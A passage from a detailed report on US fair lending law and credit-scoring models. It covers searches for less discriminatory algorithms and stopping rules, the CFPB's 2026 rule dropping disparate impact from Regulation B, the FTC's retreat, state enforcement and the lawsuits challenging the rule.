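Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their repayment rates (with *r*₁ the higher), and *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the total numbers of repayers and defaulters. With 1,000 people in each group, repayment rates of 90% and 80%, and *c* = 1, the threshold is 1 − (1,000/1,700) × 0.10, or about 0.94. A model with an AUC of 0.80 typically reaches about 0.45. But the theorem assumes that whoever builds the rule knows who will repay. It shows that a fairer rule can exist, but not that a lender could learn one from application data.

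Computational difficulty is a weaker objection than it sounds. Finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. But Laufer and colleagues also prove that a firm with full information about the population can efficiently get as close to the best answer as it likes. If an alternative qualifies by improving on the lender's model by some minimum amount, the lender doesn't need to find the best one.

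In their experiments, they used the simplest search: they retrained the same kind of model up to 100 times and kept the one with the smallest disparity on a separate sample. On a dataset for predicting income, this reduced the disparity on fresh data by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and 0.6 to 1.0 for random forests. The random forests also became slightly better at predicting, while logistic regression became worse. On the German loan data, which is much smaller and had little disparity before the search, the search made no significant difference.

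Even on the income data, the random forest that the search selected turned out to be the least discriminatory candidate only 30% to 37% of the time. A lender searching in good faith will often reject a model that later proves fairer, so finding such a model in its files is poor evidence of bad faith.

### When to stop

A lender can always train one more model. In December 2025, Hays and colleagues proposed a rule for when to stop a search that repeats the same randomized training. The lender decides how much a given reduction in disparity is worth and estimates the cost of training another model. It stops when the expected improvement from one more model is worth less than that cost.

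The lender doesn't know that expected improvement, but it can calculate a ceiling for it. If the smallest gap after *t* models is *g*, the ceiling is

*g* × [1 − ((*t* − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(*t* − 1))],

where δ is the accepted risk of error. The part in brackets limits the probability that the next model will beat the best so far, and the formula pessimistically assumes that a better model would have no gap at all. Take δ = 5% and a best gap of 16 percentage points. After 100 models, the next one can be expected to reduce the gap by at most 1.2 points, and after 1,000 by at most 0.16. The lender can check the ceiling after every model without weakening the guarantee.

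In the experiments, after about 60 models, each new one brought a true gain of only hundredths of a percent. Under the stopping rule, training usually continued for tens of models past the ideal stopping point, and longer for logistic regression and for the mortgage data. Training cost about $0.00004 a model, though a large lender would pay more.

A lender could show this calculation to an examiner as evidence of a reasonable search, but it does not rule out a better model that uses other inputs or is of a different type. The guarantee also assumes that each model is an independent draw, so it does not apply to searches that use earlier results to decide what to try next.

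### Equal approval rates may be the wrong target

All these searches depend on the chosen measure of disparity. In *Modernizing Fair Lending*, Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) argue that fair lending practice has focused too narrowly on approval rates and interest rates, and should also consider how accurately a model identifies creditworthy people in each group.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 white applicants and 800 of 1,000 Black applicants would repay, and a model approves 500 from each group. The adverse impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if 480 of the approved white applicants and only 410 of the approved Black applicants would repay, the model has refused 40% of the white applicants who would repay and 49% of the Black applicants who would. For Black applicants, the model is barely better than choosing at random, and a search based only on approval rates would not detect the problem. The Upstart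 monitor's criteria excluded alternatives that were meaningfully less accurate at predicting risk for another protected group, but the monitor did not get as far as checking this for the alternative it found.

### What lenders do

Lenders' own searches are mostly much simpler than researchers'. Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators for *The Fair Lending Model*, published in June 2026. Most of those who described a search said drop-one analysis was the main method, although several thought it no longer worked for complex models. A few lenders, however, trained thousands of candidate models. One engineer had used an adversarial method and found it far more effective than drop-one.

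Lenders are this cautious partly because they fear using race data. Many keep the people who build models away from the race data and the test results. One engineer said that builders were told only that they had to change a model, and had to guess how. Another lender gives its builders an automatic bias estimate but limits how often they can run it, in case repeated runs reveal too much about applicants' race.

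Examinations were the main reason lenders did this work, well ahead of private lawsuits. One lawyer said the aim was mostly to "avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam". An engineer reported that firms tested mainly for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that. Because examiners wanted documentation, some lenders put more effort into justifying a model than into improving it. The sample leaves out small lenders, and participants may have described their employers' programs too favorably, so typical practice could well be weaker than this.

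A lender's business side usually decides how much accuracy to give up, and the limits vary widely. Some lenders in the interviews accept a loss of 1% to 2%, and others accept none. Relman Colfax knew of institutions that set the limit at a 5% fall in KS, a common measure of how well a model separates borrowers who repay from those who default. If the original model had a KS of 0.50, that limit would allow an alternative with a KS of 0.475. An interviewee in the study by Black and colleagues had met modelers who would reject an alternative at 0.49. Model B, whose AUC is 0.25% lower than model A's, would pass a 1% limit but fail a limit of zero.

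Allowing no loss of accuracy rules out most alternatives before the search begins, because the lender has already tuned its current model to do as well as possible on that measure. It also seems inconsistent with how lenders treat accuracy elsewhere. One interviewee asked why a lender that lets a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it can't accept the same loss to reduce a disparity.

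## Whether the law requires the search, and why the Bureau changed its position

The Bureau's examiners based their demand that lenders search for a less discriminatory model on the third step of the effects test. A lender could dispute the demand by arguing that ECOA contains no effects test, that the test doesn't require lenders to search, or that acting on the search results is itself discrimination.

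### Unintended harm under ECOA

ECOA forbids lenders to "discriminate against any applicant" on a prohibited basis. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this covers unintended harm. Its closest ruling is *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), which held that the Fair Housing Act, the federal ban on discrimination in housing and home loans, covers disparate impact. The Court asked whether the statute's text refers to the consequences of actions and not only to people's mindset, and whether covering disparate impact fits the statute's purpose. Section 804(a) of the housing law met the test because it forbids anyone to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. The main employment laws have a similar phrase, "otherwise adversely affect".

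ECOA has no such phrase, and the Bureau's present case rests mainly on that absence. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, agrees. In *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), it adds that a lender can hardly discriminate "on the basis of" a trait it never considered.

The best reply comes from the next section of the housing law, section 805(a), which forbids lenders to "discriminate against any person" in making a home loan or setting its terms because of race. It has no "otherwise" phrase and reads much like ECOA, yet the Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact too. The Bureau answers that the Court barely explained this part of its ruling. It adds that section 805 is closely tied to section 804 and contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if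 only intent mattered. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, excuse conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as using age in a sound scoring model. These differences are real, but the Bureau still has to explain why a holding on nearly the same words doesn't apply to ECOA, and this is the weakest part of its argument.

Another clause is weaker evidence for either side. When a court sets punitive damages under ECOA, it considers how far the lender's violation was intentional, and consumer advocates infer that some violations must be unintentional. The Bureau replies that the clause may only distinguish degrees of intent. But a lender can also accidentally violate ECOA's procedural rules, such as the requirement to give rejected applicants reasons, so the clause has a use whether or not the act covers disparate impact.

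The legislative history favors the effects test. The Senate committee wrote in its 1976 report that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The Office of Legal Counsel objects that Congress chose the word "discriminate" in 1974 and that a report written two years later can't show what Congress meant by it. That objection is weaker for race than for sex. Congress added race to ECOA only in 1976, and the CFPB itself says Congress reenacted the whole statute that year, so the report accompanied the text that a Black applicant would sue under. Still, today's Supreme Court gives committee reports little weight against statutory text.

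Lower courts have mostly accepted the effects test without examining it closely. The CFPB counts two federal appeals courts that found disparate impact liability under ECOA and two that assumed it without deciding. The Office of Legal Counsel counts three that assumed it and none that squarely held that it exists. The office treats the clearest endorsement, by the Ninth Circuit in 1982, as a remark in a case about a different issue, and it knows of no court that has applied the 2015 test to ECOA.

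The same office had given the Bureau different advice in February 2018. The Bureau had asked whether its traditional reading was still reasonable after the 2015 ruling, and the office informally said yes. At the time, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and the office now looks for the statute's single best meaning. But courts don't owe the Bureau's new reading deference either, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) calls it unclear whether they will agree with it. A court that starts from the text will probably side with the Bureau, but a judge could reasonably disagree based on section 805(a).

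### The duty to search

Even if ECOA covers disparate impact, it may not require the invented lender using model A to look for model B. Emily Black, Pauline Kim and colleagues argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that the law should require a reasonable search. Because of model multiplicity, they reason, a lender that settles on a model with a large disparity may be causing avoidable harm. Like the NCRC, they add that the lender is better placed than a rejected applicant to find the alternative. In June 2024, consumer groups including the Consumer Federation of America urged the Bureau to impose the same duty on lenders.

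The old commentary to Regulation B gives this view some support, because a lender that never looked for an alternative has little basis for claiming that none would have met its business need.

Others argue that courts give this task to the challenger. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), which the Federal Reserve Board cited beside *Griggs* when it adopted the effects test, the Supreme Court left it to the workers to show that another hiring test would meet the employer's needs with less racial effect. The 2015 housing ruling likewise required the plaintiff to show an available alternative before a court could reject a business justification. Supporters of the effects test can't easily set these cases aside, because the Senate report they rely on told courts to follow the employment cases "especially with respect to the allocations of burdens of proof".

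The challenger's side has the stronger argument about what a court would have required. But the burden of proof in a lawsuit doesn't limit what an examiner may ask a lender to do to manage its legal risk. If a lender skipped the search, a future plaintiff's expert might do it and find model B in the lender's own data. That was a good reason to search, and the examiners' directions make sense on that basis, but Regulation B never made failing to search a violation in itself.

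### Whether narrowing a gap is disparate treatment

Suppose the lender finds model B and adopts it because it approves more Black applicants. A white applicant whom model A would have approved but model B rejects could claim disparate treatment. The closest precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

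Defenders of the search argue that the firefighters had already taken the exam, whereas nobody has a claim to be scored by a model that the lender has not yet used. In the same opinion, the Court allowed an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. On this view, searching before launch is part of designing the model, and model B applies one formula to everyone.

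A lender's search for a less discriminatory model is easier to challenge as disparate treatment if it uses race data during training than if it uses the data only afterward, to choose among finished models. With a fairness penalty or adversarial debiasing, race data helps set the weight on every input.

In its 2026 rule, the CFPB greatly broadened the objection. It argued that fear of disparate impact claims compels lenders to analyze outcomes by race and encourages them to "balance" those outcomes, which could mean treating similar people differently because of race. The Bureau saw a conflict with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, but it based the rule on ECOA's text.

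The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, makes the main reply in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against the rule. The alliance objects that the Bureau gave no example of racial balancing from five decades of the effects test. It cites changes lenders did make, such as treating taxable and untaxed income differently or revising how they handle criminal records. It also argues that credit is not zero-sum, so removing an unnecessary barrier helps some borrowers and hurts none.

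The lack of examples seriously weakens the Bureau's case, since its examiners had spent years reviewing lenders' compliance programs. But the claim that nobody loses is too strong for scoring models. With model B, the hypothetical lender still makes 960 loans, but 40 fewer go to white applicants. Nobody has to lose if the lender finds a better predictor and expands its lending, but a search doesn't always produce that result.

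### From the executive order to the rule

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws that include such liability. In the rule, the CFPB wrote that it had reexamined Regulation B consistent with this order, which is the most direct explanation for the timing. But the Bureau's doubts predated the order. It had consulted the Justice Department in 2018, and in 2020, during Trump's first term, it asked the public for comments on disparate impact.

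The Bureau proposed the change on November 13, 2025, and allowed about a month for comments, over the Thanksgiving holiday. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It adopted the proposal unchanged on April 22, 2026, together with provisions that narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programs for disadvantaged groups. The rule took effect on July 21.

The rule deleted the effects test from Regulation B and its commentary, including a comment that neutral factors in credit scoring systems could be challenged under that test. The new commentary limits ECOA to disparate treatment, so a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected trait.

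The word "advantaging" could create legal risk for a lender that still wants to search. If the lender picks model B to approve more Black applicants, an opponent could argue that it designed its criteria to advantage them. The lender would answer that income and payment history predict repayment and are not proxies for race. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance, comments from the Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce reflected a fear that the Bureau would treat efforts to reduce disparities as disparate treatment.

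Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their compliance, and keep measuring how their policies affect different groups. The Bureau declined. It considered the first request too detailed for a regulation and said it had no authority to advise on the other laws that might require such testing. It didn't forbid these practices, but a cautious lender would have wanted a clearer answer.

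### What the Bureau said about models

Many commenters argued that the effects test matters most for automated models, because intent is hard to prove when a program makes the decision. The CFPB replied that a disparate treatment claim can still apply to a model whose neutral inputs are proxies or pretexts. It added that the effects test may burden AI developers and users, holding back models that could expand access to credit. Any gap in coverage, it wrote, would be "a choice of Congress".

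The first of these answers doesn't address the commenters' point. The examiners had traced disparities to some card lenders' models but hadn't reported that anyone intended them. Under the new rule, a lender could keep such a model even if it knew of an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity, provided it didn't choose its model because of race.

The CFPB's claim about innovation is plausible but rests on little evidence. The National Fair Housing Alliance quotes a contrary comment from the Innovation Council, whose members include Upstart and the payments company Block. The council described disparate impact liability as part of a "pro-innovation framework" that could widen access to credit and lower prices.

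In its cost-benefit analysis, the CFPB expected lenders to save money on testing and auditing models, documenting business needs and evaluating alternative lending strategies, much the same tasks its examiners had ordered in 2023 and 2024. It lacked the data to estimate the savings in dollars, but put the one-time cost of adjusting at no more than $5,600 to $9,600 per lender.

The Bureau conceded that the rule may make some consumers more likely to be refused credit or to pay more. It expected other laws to limit this harm by discouraging lenders from changing their practices. But lenders that keep testing because of those laws also save less money. When a commenter pointed this out, the Bureau acknowledged that the rule might not produce savings, though it still expected some, such as lower examination costs.

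It is unclear whether the Bureau ever formally withdrew its 2023 to 2025 statements on the search for alternatives, but this matters little now because the rule removed their legal basis. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the Bureau told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, followed on August 7, 2026. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* announced that it would no longer bring disparate impact claims in any context. The FTC said that it lacked the authority to bring them and, independently, that they were bad policy and at odds with the Constitution. It also objected to estimating race from surnames and addresses, citing criticism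 of high error rates for minorities. The method does make errors, but better data would address the objection without abolishing the claims. Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* reports that the FTC also modified the obligations in three settlements from the Biden years.

### The law that remains

Private borrowers can still sue under ECOA and ask a court to reject the Bureau's reading, but ECOA protects a lender that acts in good faith in conformity with an official Bureau regulation, even if a court later finds the regulation invalid. A lender sued over a model it used after July 2026 would surely invoke this defense. It's arguable whether the defense applies, because the new rule permits lenders to ignore disparate impact but doesn't require them to.

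For home loans, the Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact, because the Bureau can't change that law or overrule the 2015 decision. However, Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026) lists the housing department and the Justice Department, which enforce the Act, among the agencies that have rejected or stepped back from disparate impact. Private plaintiffs can still bring these cases, but the Act doesn't cover credit cards or ordinary car loans, the products whose models the Bureau's examiners had criticized.

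For those products, state law now matters more. In December 2025, New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted rules that set out how disparate impact works under the state's antidiscrimination law, including in lending. Mortgage bankers have sued to overturn the rules.

Massachusetts has already applied the theory of disparate impact to a scoring model. In July 2025, its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest's model penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones by using the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. It also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Earnest agreed to set up testing and internal controls. The settlement set no precedent, but it gave lenders a reason to keep testing after the federal agencies had stopped asking them to. A national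 lender that uses one model everywhere may find it simplest to test that model for all its customers.

### The lawsuits against the rule

On May 27, 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the earliest known suit against the Bureau over the rule, in federal court in Washington, DC. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B* (2026) describes the alliance and Rise Economy, a California nonprofit, as the first consumer advocacy organizations to challenge the rule.

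The other two plaintiffs are companies that help lenders comply with fair lending law. One of them, SolasAI, sells software for finding and reducing bias in credit models. Both say they have lost work as lenders cut back in response to the rule. The companies have an interest in saying so, but if they are right, some lenders had begun to reduce their testing before the rule took effect.

The plaintiffs argue that the Bureau misread ECOA, disregarded evidence from commenters and skipped a required review of the effects on small businesses. They also argue that Russell Vought, the Bureau's acting director, holds the post unlawfully and so could not issue the rule. They want the court to strike down the rule, which took effect in July despite the suit.

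A second challenge followed on October 29, 2026, in federal court in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs are the National Urban League (a civil rights organization) and an association of Massachusetts community development groups. Lawyers from the NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent them. The plaintiffs challenge the same three parts of the rule: disparate impact, discouragement and special purpose credit programs.

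The effect of any ruling will depend on the court's reasons as well as on who wins. If a court holds that ECOA covers disparate impact, the Bureau can't restore its new reading by writing another rule unless a higher court reverses the decision or Congress amends the law. If a court strikes the rule down over procedure or Vought's appointment, the old wording returns, but the Bureau could try to issue the rule again, and whether ECOA covers disparate impact would remain unsettled.
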